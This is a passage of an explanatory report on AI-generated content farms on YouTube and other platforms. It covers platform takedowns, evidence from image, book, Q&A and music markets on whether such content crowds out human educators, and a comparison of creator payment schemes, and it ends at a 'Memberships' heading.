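Governments can also press platforms to act. Between 1 January and 10 July 2026, Brazil's health ministry identified 97 YouTube profiles on which AI-generated doctors and other health workers promised unproven cures. Some targeted old people, and some sold e-books or paid services. In early September the government's lawyers gave Google 72 hours to remove the material or make clear that the characters were artificial, according to NovoEste's *Governo identifica 97 médicos falsos de IA no Youtube e aciona Google* (2026) ("Government identifies 97 fake AI doctors on YouTube and notifies Google").

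By 30 September, Google had removed 46 channels and 11 videos. Band's *Após pedido da AGU, Google remove 46 canais de médicos* ("After request from the government's lawyers, Google removes 46 doctor channels") reports that Google cited breaches of platform policy, fraud and identity theft. None of these is a payout rule, although YouTube's first example of a barred persona had been an AI doctor since July. Demonetisation alone would not have stopped the profiles that sold e-books.

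The lawyers had a strong legal position. Brazil's Supreme Court has ruled on platforms' responsibility for illegal material that users post, and a 2026 decree turned its criteria into specific duties. False medical promises can break the law, but a made-up story about a slave rebellion normally doesn't, so no ministry is likely to send Google a list of channels like Liturgy of Fear.

### Human creators who lose out

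Constantin's June article describes makers of faceless channels who do all their work by hand and say YouTube's campaign against slop has hurt them, because its recommendations now favour people who appear on camera. Their main complaint is about ranking, which can reduce a channel's income even if the channel remains eligible to earn money. The creators may be right, but they can't prove it, because YouTube doesn't tell creators when it ranks them lower and new competition from AI channels can also reduce their views.

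YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Since viewers often mistake human-made videos for AI, the ratings will probably count against some human work. Viewers could also rate a film on a contested part of Black history as slop just because they dislike its subject.

YouTube has wrongly withdrawn a creator's payments at least once. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, describes a patient with the paralysing disease ALS who has a Neuralink brain implant and speaks with an AI voice. YouTube withdrew the patient's payments, then later apologised and restored them. YouTube admits in *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained* that its automated decisions on advertising are not always right, and says creators can ask for a review.

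The system that closes groups of channels could make more harmful mistakes. Louderback warns that it may catch honest studios, podcast networks and companies that publish translations, because they too share templates, schedules and equipment. A diaspora newsroom that posts the same bulletin on three channels, in English, Yoruba and Igbo, would form a group of about average size.

Google reports that fewer than 1% of these terminations are overturned. Louderback replies that 1% is still about 500 groups, and that the figure leaves out everyone who did not appeal or who appealed and lost. If 5% of the system's accusations were wrong in practice, as in its tests, it would have closed about 6,500 channels by mistake, at least five times as many as the overturn rate implies. The true figure could be lower, since the system also requires evidence that the channels are connected and people check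 the unclear cases.

A mistaken suspension from the partner programme hurts an honest creator more than a correct one hurts a farm. Suspended creators have 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days. The educator with 400,000 loyal views and 228 paying members earns about $2,000 a month, so 90 days without pay would cost her about $6,000, six times what the farm in the example spends on a replacement channel. She also can't easily open another channel, because her audience knows her by the one she has.

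### No measurement before and after

Nobody outside YouTube appears to have measured how much AI-made material the platform shows both before and after any of these changes. Kapwing's figure of 21%, which Net Influencer was still quoting in July 2026, dates from October 2025, three months after the "inauthentic content" rule took effect. Without an earlier figure from the same method, it shows only that plenty of AI material remained under the new rule.

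Repeating the test today would be of limited help because AI clips are harder to recognise than they were in 2025, so a lower count could mean better fakes rather than fewer. View totals are also hard to compare over time because YouTube announced a change in how it counts views in August 2026. Mendez (2026) reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that creators expected the change to bring a deluge of AI content. The most useful figure would be the share of YouTube's payments that goes to mass-produced AI channels, which YouTube could calculate but does not publish.

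The remaining evidence that people still expected to make money is indirect. Adavia Davis was collecting payments for his automated history documentaries in late 2025, after YouTube's first rule change, and one-click explainer videos spread in autumn 2026, after the second. The rules may have kept other people from starting, and some who did start may have earned nothing, as happened to the makers of the Jonestown Shorts. But BBC News Brasil published its findings on the slavery-fantasy channels in August 2026, a month after YouTube barred videos designed to shock people into watching.

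## Are human educators being crowded out?

Some human educators say that AI-made videos are taking their audience. They may well be right, but none appears to have published the view or income records that would prove it. The strongest evidence comes from other fields. After AI pictures reached two large image sites, existing contributors uploaded roughly 10% to 20% less of their own work.

Cheap competition can hurt an educator in several ways. She can lose views, or keep her views and earn less from each one. She can become harder to find, and so keep her regular viewers but gain few new ones, which does little harm in the first year but a lot over five. She can also give up or never start, in which case she is missing from most of the figures.

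### What educators report

Pete Kelly makes history documentaries for his YouTube channel, History Time. He told 404 Media in 2025 that it used to be enough to research, write, narrate and edit a video, but that a newcomer can now do "the same thing in a day instead of it taking six months". He objected that the AI videos are inaccurate and repeat what is already on the internet, whereas he works largely from offline journals and books. The speed of AI production is a good reason to expect human creators to lose viewers, but Kelly's account doesn't measure any loss.

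The reporter who interviewed Kelly plays YouTube videos most nights to fall asleep. One night he woke when the narrator of a two-hour history video got stuck on a single noise. Autoplay had started the video, which had 2.3 million views and came from Sleepless Historian, a channel he had never seen. By the next night, his YouTube homepage was full of that channel and imitators such as Historian Sleepy and The Snoozetorian. The AI video almost certainly replaced another one he would have played. Adavia Davis seems to earn 96 cents per 1,000 views from his sleep documentaries. At that rate, 2.3 million views would bring in about $2,200, which is excellent pay for a day's work but far too little for six months' work.

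Kahlil Greene, a historian whose newsletter competes with accounts that invent Black history, wrote in September 2026 that such an account can produce a week of posts in an afternoon, while each of his pieces takes days. Because he publishes daily, he employs people to find records such as census pages and court filings and to check each finished draft against every source. He has no advertisers, so subscribers pay these wages, and fewer than 5% of his followers subscribe.

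Greene therefore loses no advertising money when an AI account takes a view from him, but he may lose a future subscriber. If a subscription costs $5 a month, a thousand followers bring in at most $250 a month. He would lose up to that much if a thousand people came across an AI account first and never found him.

Greene's 5% figure can't show a decline without an earlier figure to compare it with. He also says platforms have removed some of his videos and trolls have reported his account in bulk, and he worries that a platform will limit his reach without telling him. Any of these could lose him followers even if no AI accounts existed.

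Kurzgesagt, a large science channel known for its animation, posted a 12-minute video titled *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* in October 2025. The channel's own description, reproduced in TheTVDB's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025), is milder than the title. It warns of convincing falsehoods and too much information, and promises that Kurzgesagt's videos will stay human-made. The video also promotes the channel's calendar, according to WordSpike's summary, *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025).

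People asking for support have a reason to stress the threat, and Greene's article asks for subscribers. But people who really were losing their audience would make the same appeal, so the incentive is a reason to look for figures but little evidence that the threat is exaggerated.

### What the available figures cover

Public view counts are the easiest record to get, but they can mislead. In August 2025, many YouTube creators' view counts fell because ad-blocking tools kept YouTube from counting some people who were still watching. Geerling pointed out in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* that the drop still mattered because sponsors base their payments largely on view counts. Kurzgesagt's warning came out about two months later, and a creator looking at falling view counts that autumn could easily have blamed AI.

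Figures on income come mostly from surveys of illustrators and designers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% of about 300 Japanese visual creators surveyed in March and April 2026 said generative AI had cut their income over the past year. In another Japanese survey, covered in The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, the share was about 12%, and 2.7% had lost more than half their income. Both surveys rely on what people believe caused the loss. The main reason in the first was fewer orders from companies, and in the second clients also demanded lower fees and shorter deadlines, but a history channel funded by advertising and memberships has no such clients.

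The evidence on discovery comes from Kapwing's single new account, whose feed was a fifth AI-made, and from the reporter's homepage. Each shows what one person was offered, but not which human-made videos would have appeared otherwise. Nobody seems to have tracked over time where educators' videos rank when people search for a subject.

Least is known about how many educators start or quit. YouTube does not break down the members of its partner programme by subject, and the count of channels from archived web pages ends before most of the AI video appeared. No source records a historian who looked at the competition in 2026 and decided not to open a channel.

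### Two image sites with a before and an after

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, economists look for a market that AI entered on a known date and a similar market that it hardly reached. They then subtract the change in the second from the change in the first. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two markets would have changed by the same amount without AI.

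*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that journalists and businesses license. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers disclosed them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of a large group of markets for pictures that contain brand names, and those markets served as the comparison. The site charges the same price for every image and pays the artist a third of the net price.

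From the seventh month after the announcement, artists uploaded about 20% fewer images made without AI than expected from the comparison markets. The number of artists uploading any such images fell by 22%, though some of those who stopped had switched completely to AI rather than left the trade. Sales of images made without AI fell by 32%, or about 12% per remaining artist. Income per remaining artist also fell by about 12%, because the price was fixed.

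Buyers as a group did better. Total sales rose by 48% on the main estimate, but Goldberg and Lam knew only whether an image had sold, not when, so they assumed that every sale came in the first month. When they spread sales over later months instead, the rise in total sales shrank to 13%, while the fall for images made without AI stayed at about a third, so the loss to human artists is the more reliable finding.

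Some artists also seem to have reacted before much competition had arrived. In the first six months after the announcement, uploads of images made without AI were down by 14%. Artists may have expected to lose sales, or they may have objected to the policy.

According to the paper's abstract, smaller niche markets are particularly at risk. But most of the paper's estimates of the changes in markets below and above the median size of 374 images suggest the opposite.

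| Change from the seventh month on | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|
| All images uploaded | +163% | +85% |
| Images made without AI | −13% | −25% |
| Artists uploading images made without AI | −18% | −25% |
| Sales of all images | +63% | +35% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −23% | −38% |
| Share of new images made without AI that sold | −7 percentage points | −4 percentage points |

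Many AI images entered the small markets, as the theory of fixed costs predicts, and many of them sold, so buyers had evidently wanted more choice. Human artists lost less in these markets than in large ones on every measure except the share of new images that sold. That share was roughly a third before AI arrived, and it fell further in small markets because artists kept uploading while buyers moved away. The artists may have been slower to notice, or less dependent on the money. Either way, more of them could leave later, which would bear out the warning in the abstract.

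Artists on the second site, Pixiv, are in a situation closer to an educator's. People look at their anime-style pictures for free, and the artists try to turn admirers into paying subscribers, much as Greene does. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses the launch of the NovelAI image generator on 3 October 2022 as its starting date. The software drew single pictures well but struggled to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. By November, 22% of new illustrations were AI-made, against 4% of comics, so the paper uses comic artists as the comparison group.

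Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv adopted AI. Among the rest, illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. Those who linked to commercial websites, for instance to sell subscriptions, cut theirs by 14.3%. The 1% who had been posting most made disproportionately large cuts.

Kim and colleagues argue that competition was one reason artists stopped posting, though anger that AI companies had trained on their work may also have contributed. Each illustration received fewer bookmarks after the launch, so viewers' attention had moved. Artists who mostly drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, lost more bookmarks and cut their uploads more than artists who drew other characters. Anger about training would probably not follow that pattern so closely, though artists may well feel angriest where AI copies are most common.

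The most exposed 15% of illustrators also changed what they drew. They avoided tags common on AI pictures and spread their work over more characters. A history educator could similarly move from Roman daily life to a subject that content farms have not yet found, but this would not help her much, because a farm can follow her within a week.

Artists who leave a website may still be working. On DeviantArt, another art site, digital artists posted about 21% less than artists in media less exposed to AI, but posting on Instagram barely changed among those who also had accounts there. Similarly, if an educator gave up YouTube for a newsletter, YouTube's figures would show a departure and the newsletter company's would show a new entrant.

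### Books, commissions, questions and songs

Two good studies of the e-book market seem at first to contradict each other. Reimers and Waldfogel looked at all 479,000 books released in eight Amazon subcategories between 2008 and 2025. They followed groups of authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output normally changes over a career. These authors' output was steady until mid-2023 and then rose above its old level. About 10% of the books established authors released from 2023 to 2025 contained AI text, compared with more than 40% for new authors. In the latest version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that established authors' output of books without AI has stayed stable.

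Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book in self-published fiction fell even for books without AI text, though not in every genre. Books without AI text held about 88% of the places among the sample's 25 best sellers in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, but about 63% where AI books were most common. Revenue per book without AI text rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre group where AI books appeared last and were least common.

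Both findings can be true, since an author may release three books a year instead of two and earn less from each. Neither study tracked authors' total income, and release counts are a poor measure of it. Neither had a market unaffected by generative AI for comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel compared authors with their own past, while Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres with one another and call their evidence observational.

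Commissioned pictures are a contrary case. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the sudden leak of an advanced image generator as its starting date and found that orders and total revenue rose afterwards while the average price fell. Most of the extra orders were cheap personal ones, from customers who could not afford a picture at the old price. The artists already in the market kept most of the market and most of the gain. YouTube viewers already pay nothing, so cheaper production can't attract them through lower prices, although it can supply videos on subjects that nobody covered.

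On question-and-answer sites, AI competes by answering the questions itself. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

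*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) gives a different picture for the discussion site Reddit. It studies Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. Google lists both ordinary and adult Reddit communities in its results but leaves the adult ones out of its AI answers, so the paper uses them as a comparison group. Comments in the ordinary communities rose by about 12% relative to the adult ones. People who ask a factual question may be satisfied with the AI answer, while people who want to read about others' experiences may follow the link to Reddit. Comments are an imperfect measure of visits, since most visitors to Reddit never write any.

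Figures for music measure only how many AI-made tracks are uploaded. According to *Dream machine* (2026), the streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that 44% of newly uploaded tracks were AI-made, about 75,000 a day. That implies around 95,000 other tracks a day. A track that nobody plays takes no listeners or income from musicians, and there seems to be no causal study yet of how AI-made music affects their income.

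### How much of this applies to education?

Pixiv is probably the best guide to what will happen with history videos. On both, viewing is free and income depends on turning attention into support. Pixiv's losses were larger among people trying to earn money and in subjects with the most AI activity, and both conditions apply to history videos. The stock-image site is also like YouTube in that sellers can't set the price and earn more only by selling more.

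But a journalist who needs a stock picture of a petrol pump doesn't care who took it, whereas many viewers come back to Kelly because they like how he tells a story. That loyalty should make an educator's losses smaller than an illustrator's, or at least slower.

Buyers on the stock-image site could see whether a picture was good, and the site labeled AI images. As a result, weaker artists left first, and the average quality of images made without AI, measured by how likely each was to sell, rose slightly. History videos lack this protection because viewers can't see whether they are accurate. An educator who spends six months on archival research but has a dull voice may leave before a more charming one who reads Wikipedia aloud.

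An illustrator can also draw nine pictures instead of ten, but Kelly, who spends six months on each documentary, can hardly make 10% fewer. An educator with high fixed costs is more likely to carry on until the income no longer covers them and then stop altogether, like the educator in the free-entry example who needs two thirds of the niche to break even. If a small community has five educators and loses the 18% that small image markets lost, it loses about one person, who may be the only one able to read the language of the relevant archive.

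### Other reasons an educator's views might fall

Human competition has grown too. At the YouTube upload rate used in *Measured from the feed* (2026), people add 7.3 billion videos a year, over a third of the total uploaded in the site's first twenty years. The paper estimates that people will generate about 7.2 billion AI clips in 2026, but these come to about 1% of YouTube's uploads in running time, because the clips average 6.5 seconds and a random sample of YouTube videos averaged 615. The estimate covers only short generated clips, so it leaves out the six-hour documentaries that content farms assemble from still pictures and a synthetic voice.

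YouTube may also have changed what it recommends. Constantin argues that YouTube cannot reliably use its signals to distinguish a faceless channel run by one person with a microphone from one run by a bot farm. Its system for suppressing low-quality AI material reportedly targeted Kurzgesagt by mistake, giving the channel its worst-performing upload since 2013. If so, the system did more measurable damage to that video than the AI material did, a harm similar to the wrongful demonetisation other creators have suffered.

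Advertising rates vary with the season and the economy, so a channel can earn less in January than in December from the same number of views. Channels may also lose viewers who ask a chatbot who Thomas Fuller was instead of opening a video about him. AI causes that loss, but removing every content farm from YouTube would not reverse it.

An educator can tell some of these causes apart from her own records, because YouTube shows creators where their viewers came from.

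| Possible cause | What she would probably see |
|---|---|
| AI-made videos on her subject | Fewer new viewers, steady regulars, worst in subjects with many farms |
| More human competitors | The same pattern, in farmed and unfarmed subjects alike |
| Changed recommendations | A sudden drop for one format on one date, whatever the subject |
| Lower advertising rates | Steady views, less money per 1,000 |
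| AI answers replacing visits | Fewer viewers from search engines, steady numbers from YouTube's own feed |
| Changed counting | Fewer counted views, steady income and comments |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart because the difference shows up only in comparisons across many subjects, not in any single channel's records.

### Educators who hold on or gain

Mark Garilao, the student who makes AI kitten videos, told MPR News that plenty of people want to see them, and his nearly 600,000 subscribers suggest he is right. In the same report, Jason Koebler of 404 Media said that mass-produced AI material was crushing other creators by diverting attention from them. How much attention a kitten video diverts from a history educator depends on whether the viewer would otherwise have watched history. Many of the extra sales in the small image markets suggest that some AI videos add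 to total viewing and take little from other creators.

Loyal audiences can even grow more loyal. In the trial on AI pictures, subscribers to the German newspaper were slightly less likely to cancel after they learnt how poor they were at spotting fakes. An educator can make the same point by correcting a fake, and her correction is easier to find in a small niche. So few pages mention Solomon Fairfax that the first historian to post a careful video about him has a good chance of appearing beside the invented story in search results. That video then leads viewers to her videos about real rebels. This works only for viewers who doubt the story and look up the name, and she has to spend time on the farm's subjects instead of her own.

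Educators can also use the tools, as Zou and Xu's team did after more than ten years of making professional short videos, but audiences may trust the results less. *PaperTok* (2026) describes a tool that turns research papers into short videos. Of 100 viewers, 36 trusted the videos less once they knew AI had made them, and 55 said it had no effect. Among 18 researchers, 12 trusted them less, a larger share, although the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

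Book readers also noticed a difference, whether or not the AI text was labeled. In 2023, books with AI text drew about 35% fewer ratings than the same authors' other books, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. The gap has since narrowed, apparently because the software improved. An educator who adopts AI may therefore reach fewer people with each video but still gain overall if she can make several for what one used to cost. Black history audiences, who have seen AI used to mock and deceive them, may be less forgiving than readers of romance novels.

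### A study that could settle it

The natural test would study educators the way Kim and colleagues studied illustrators. It would compare educators in subjects with many AI-made videos to those in subjects with few, before and after YouTube stopped paying a large number of farms. If farms crowd educators out, educators in the subjects with many AI-made videos should gain once the farms are no longer paid.

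The researchers would first list, say, sixty subjects, from slave revolts and Roman daily life to Welsh lessons and the history of canals. For each subject they would search YouTube for a fixed set of names and terms and calculate what share of the views went to mass-produced channels. They would use records from before the payout change, since the farms' later behaviour is part of what they want to measure. They would then list every human educator active in each subject at the start and follow them all, including those who stop, because a list made afterwards would leave out anyone who had already stopped.

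YouTube's July 2026 rule has the best-documented date. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) reported that it applies to every member of the partner programme, so the comparison has to be between subjects. Suppose that after the rule, the typical educator's monthly views rise 5% in subjects with many content farms, from 80,000 to 84,000, and fall 5% in other subjects, from 100,000 to 95,000. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between these changes, a gain of 10 percentage points.

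The researchers would have to check that the rule reduced uploads from the farms, because demonetised videos still compete for viewers. If uploads didn't fall, finding no change for educators wouldn't show whether the farms were crowding them out. A wave of removals would be a stronger test. Google's system closed 130,000 channels in six months, which would be an excellent test if Google published the dates and subjects.

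Content farms also switch subjects. If they left slave revolts for canals, the canal historians would do worse, which would widen the gap between the two groups and make the study overestimate how much the slave-revolt historians had gained. Measuring the farms' share of every subject each month would reveal such shifts.

Changes to YouTube's rules and seasonal viewing could distort the comparison. Mendez reported that YouTube announced a new way of counting views in August 2026, a month after the payout rule. The change should affect all subjects, but perhaps not all formats, so the researchers should compare long videos with long videos and also record watch time, likes and comments. Black history channels draw extra viewers every February, so the researchers should compare each month with the same month a year earlier. The entry requirements double on 1 February 2027, which will keep out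 some new educators, so any count of people who start earning should treat that date as a break in the data.

The release of Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on 22 September 2026 allows the reverse experiment. Zou and Xu date the new method of making animated explainers to that release, and within a week an industry newsletter wrote that such videos had "taken over the timeline". The method works for anything that software can draw, such as a diagram of an orbit, but is little use for filmed interviews. Educators who rely on animation should therefore have done worse after that date than educators who film people and places. If they did, and educators in subjects that content farms cover gained when a purge removed competing videos, a rise in human rivals or a change in advertising rates could not easily explain both results.

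The study would need many channels. Suppose the change in a channel's views from one half-year to the next typically varies by 60% in either direction, which is modest for YouTube. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect, the size of the Pixiv result, the researchers would need about 560 educators in each group. For a 20% effect, they would need about 140. There are probably not 140 people making careful videos about slave revolts, so the study could show whether educators in farmed subjects lose views on average, but it would reveal little about Black history alone.

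Because only view counts are public, the researchers would have to ask educators for their payment records, and those who feel they have lost the most would be the most willing to send them. The researchers could ask everyone on the original list, pay them to take part, and check whether the public view counts of those who refused had changed in the same way as those of the participants. YouTube already has the views, income, search positions and closing dates of every channel involved.

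## Which ways of paying creators would reward accuracy in small communities?

If cheaply made videos do crowd out careful ones, a platform could base pay on something other than raw views. None of the large platforms pays for accuracy itself, because somebody would have to check every claim. The alternatives base pay on things that are easier to observe, such as whether a topic has too few videos, whether a person made the video, how loyal viewers are, or what they think of the video later. Each of these measures helps careful educators only where it tends to go with accuracy.

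### A bonus for videos in short supply

Chaimanowong offers a way to encourage handmade work without an AI detector. The model includes a platform, its viewers and its creators. Viewers and creators vary in their tastes within one topic, and each creator can make at most one video. A handmade video costs money to make and matches its creator's own taste. An AI video costs nothing to make but matches a taste drawn at random, with some tastes drawn far more often than others. The platform sees what each video earns but not how the creator made it.

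A video earns its creator (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α, where γ is the share of revenue the platform keeps, p is the share of viewers with a given taste, q is the share of videos that suit it, and α sets how strongly earnings respond to a shortage of suitable videos. If α is ½ and a taste's share of viewers is four times its share of videos, a video for that taste earns twice as much as it would if the two shares were equal.

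Without a bonus, most or all creators use AI, and videos concentrate on the tastes the software handles best. The platform can offer a fixed bonus for every video whose earnings reach a threshold, which happens only for tastes that few videos serve. A creator who shares a neglected taste collects the bonus whenever she works by hand, while an AI user collects it only when the software's random draw lands on such a taste. At best, the bonus makes creators with neglected tastes indifferent between the two methods, so some work by hand, but it never eliminates AI videos.

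In Chaimanowong's simulation, a video for a well-served taste earned 0.10, the same as it cost to make by hand. The platform paid a bonus of 0.15 to videos that earned at least 0.11, which required about 21% more viewers per video than earning 0.10 did. This raised the platform's profit per viewer by about 3%, from 0.781 to 0.806. A lower threshold brought in more revenue, but the platform paid more in bonuses, so its profit was only 0.789. Over ten rounds, in which each new AI model learned from the previous round's videos, the best bonus raised total profit by about 8%. Without a bonus, the videos drifted towards a middle taste that few viewers had.

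However, the simulated platform keeps 90% of revenue, whereas Chaimanowong puts the usual share at 30% to 45%. The paper also proves that this kind of bonus is among the best available, but at the simulation's α of ½ the proof assumes that the platform keeps no more than two thirds, so it doesn't cover the simulation. The simulation therefore shows that a bonus can pay for itself under some conditions, but not that it would on YouTube. In a simpler two-taste example, the platform did best to pay nothing once the AI served the neglected taste fairly well. Chaimanowong also cites a 2025 model by Luo, Manzoor and Yang in which creators gain from compensation but the platform earns most without it.

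For a history channel, the bigger problem is that the model accounts for viewers' tastes but not for whether a video is accurate. The educator with 400,000 loyal views in the $3,000 niche earns $1,205 and spends $2,000 on her video. An $800 bonus for any video that earns at least $1,000 would just cover her loss. The Solomon Fairfax video would also qualify, because its million-plus views would earn over $3,000 at the same rate. Each bonus would cost the platform about a third of the $2,455 it keeps from the niche if it takes 45% of the advertising revenue. A threshold also gives a farm a reason to buy fake views, because the view that reaches it earns an extra $800.

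### Money reserved for human work

Music services have gone furthest in separating human work from AI work. Tidal banned AI music in November 2026, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026), and YouTube stopped paying subscription income for fully AI-made tracks in December. The French service Deezer has published the most detail about its detector, which looks for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer reports that its detector misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human-made track in 10,000.

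Deezer doesn't recommend tracks it flags as AI-generated, and AI music gets only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, mostly attempts to collect royalties, and Deezer doesn't pay for them. Genuine plays of AI music therefore make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays, so refusing to pay for those too would hardly raise a musician's income. Limiting recommendations seems to be the main reason AI music gets so few plays. A video platform that kept recommending AI videos would save much more by not paying for them, but its viewers would still see them.

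Deezer reported its own error rates, and they are for fully AI-made audio. History videos are harder to sort because a hired actor may read an AI-written script over real photographs, leaving nothing in the sound or pictures for software to detect. Even if a video detector were as good as Deezer's, one false alarm in 10,000 could mean up to 2,000 wrongly flagged videos a day on YouTube, where people upload more than 20 million daily.

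A platform could instead ask creators to prove they are human. *Indie Streamer Vocana Launches With Royalty Calculator* (Houghton, 2026) describes a new music service that gives artists a "Verified Human Badge". A musician can prove that she is a real person by playing a concert, but a retired teacher who records local history would have to send in notes, drafts or photographs of archive boxes. That takes time she would otherwise spend on research, and a content farm can have software write convincing notes in a minute.

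### Dividing each subscriber's fee

Most music services pay from a shared pool, as YouTube does for Shorts. Under per-subscriber pay, which the industry calls user-centric, the service instead divides each subscriber's monthly fee among only the artists that person played that month.

Per-subscriber pay makes fake plays far less profitable. Suppose a million subscribers each pay $10 a month, $7 of which goes to artists, and each plays 500 tracks. Pooled pay then comes to 1.4 cents a play, so a bot with one subscription that plays 80,000 short tracks earns its owner about $1,100. With per-subscriber pay, it can earn at most $7. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) confirms that per-subscriber pay passes formal tests of fraud resistance that pooled pay fails, although it defends pooled pay and argues that platforms can manage the problem. *Revenue sharing at music streaming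 platforms* (2023) favours per-subscriber pay because it takes account of how many people listen as well as how often.

SoundCloud, a music site popular with independent artists, was the first to try this method, and Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud is about to revolutionize streaming payouts* reported that 100,000 artists were included at launch. SoundCloud (2023) applies the method to advertising income as well as subscriptions, which matters for video because most YouTube viewers don't pay.

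Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric* reports mixed results from a study by the German firm Pro Musik, which compared the two methods for 50,300 artists on SoundCloud between May and October 2022. Per-subscriber pay would raise income for only 41.5% of them and at least double it for 19%, while 38.8% would lose 40% or more. An earlier study of 118,000 SoundCloud artists by the research firm MIDiA had found that 56% would gain. The artists who gained most in the Pro Musik study had 18.8% of the plays but reached 25.4% of the listeners. Artists did better if they had many listeners relative to their plays, and if those listeners played little else and paid for more expensive subscriptions.

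A diaspora channel could do well on all three counts, since an emigrant in London may watch only a few channels and pays a British price. But dividing each subscriber's fee by watch time could also favour the farms. If a subscriber watches four hours of careful history a month and plays sixty hours of automated documentaries while asleep, 94% of her fee would go to the automated channel.

Switching to user-centric payment requires the agreement of those who would lose money from it. In a 2021 French study cited by Music Business Worldwide, the ten most popular artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties on Deezer and 12.5% on Spotify. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says a third of its label partners have agreed to the change and that he hopes to complete it by the end of 2027, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*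 ("Deezer CEO wants to be able to switch to user-centric by the end of 2027"). Belfiore (2026) notes in *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés* ("Deezer wants to change how artists are paid") that the major labels have not confirmed that date. Lanternier says Deezer gains nothing financially, since it pays out 70% of its income either way.

YouTube would be in the same position. It could divide Premium income or the Shorts pool by viewer without paying out more in total, but its largest channels would object. Ad revenue from long videos would change little, because YouTube doesn't pool it.

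### Paying by what viewers say later

A platform could also ask viewers, perhaps a month afterwards, whether a video was worth their time, and pay more for the ones they still valued. No platform seems to have tried this. The nearest evidence is about which posts a platform shows, not what it pays. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then said which posts they wanted to see more of.

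The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. A feed built from the posts that users said they valued contained less of both, but it also seemed to contain more posts that users already agreed with. A scheme that paid creators based on what users say they value would probably pay less to a content farm that publishes outrage, though it might pay more to one that publishes flattering legends.

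The users in this study answered immediately, but waiting to ask viewers would not make them better judges of accuracy if they never learned that a story was invented. Music listeners can't even reliably say whether a person made what they hear. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who stream music think their playlists contain no fully AI-made tracks, while Deezer's records show that 57% have some. Ratings would follow accuracy more closely if the platform sent viewers a historian's correction before asking them to rate the story, but someone would have to pay the historian.

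Small audiences also produce few ratings. If 2% of the 1,667 people who see a typical cheap video answer, the platform gets 33 ratings, and the measured share who liked it could easily be off by 17 percentage points. A content farm could sway that result with a dozen paid raters, and an organised group could do the same to an educator whose film it disliked. Rating whole channels instead of single videos would reduce the noise but leave new channels without a score.

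### What an educator and a farm would earn

The table applies three of these designs to the niche, using the same educator and a farm that makes 60 of the $5 videos. It keeps the number of videos and everyone's views fixed, and treats the $3,000 as a pool the platform can divide as it likes.

For payouts reserved for human work, I assume the platform catches 83% of the cheap videos, the rate at which Google's system caught offending stories read by a synthetic voice. For per-viewer pay, I assume the niche has 100,000 viewers who each bring in 3 cents. For ratings, I assume the platform multiplies a video's views by the share of viewers who later say it was worth watching.

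| Design (illustrative) | Educator's income | After her $2,000 cost | Farm's income | After its $300 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views only | $1,205 | −$795 | $300 | $0 |
| Human work only | $2,394 | +$394 | $101 | −$199 |
| Per viewer, if 60,000 viewers are her regulars | $1,803 | −$197 | $200 | −$100 |
| Per viewer, if 30,000 viewers are her regulars | $906 | −$1,094 | $350 | +$50 |
| Ratings, 80% for her and 40% for cheap videos | $1,719 | −$281 | $214 | −$86 |
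| Ratings, 60% for her and 80% for cheap videos | $1,005 | −$995 | $333 | +$33 |

Per-viewer pay helps her if her 400,000 loyal views come from many people who each watch a little, and hurts her if they come from a few enthusiasts. Ratings help her only if viewers prefer her work to the legends. A film showing that a beloved local hero never existed could easily get the scores in the last row.

Only the payout for human work covers her costs, because it almost doubles the rate for the remaining videos, to $5.96 per 1,000 views. But people who make things up by hand, as whoever wrote the "Willie Lynch letter" did, would also qualify for that rate. If a farm pays an actor $26, as in one of Caleb Chan's advertisements, to read a $5 invented script, its video would break even at about 5,200 views instead of about 10,300.

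The same rule would hurt a careful educator who uses AI for her illustrations and narration. If the software cuts the cost of her video from $2,000 to $500 and she keeps her viewers, she makes $705 a month under the present system, compared with $394 working by hand under the new one. A rule that excludes only fully AI-made work, as YouTube's does for music, would let her keep her income, but farms would then add just enough human work to qualify.

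### Memberships

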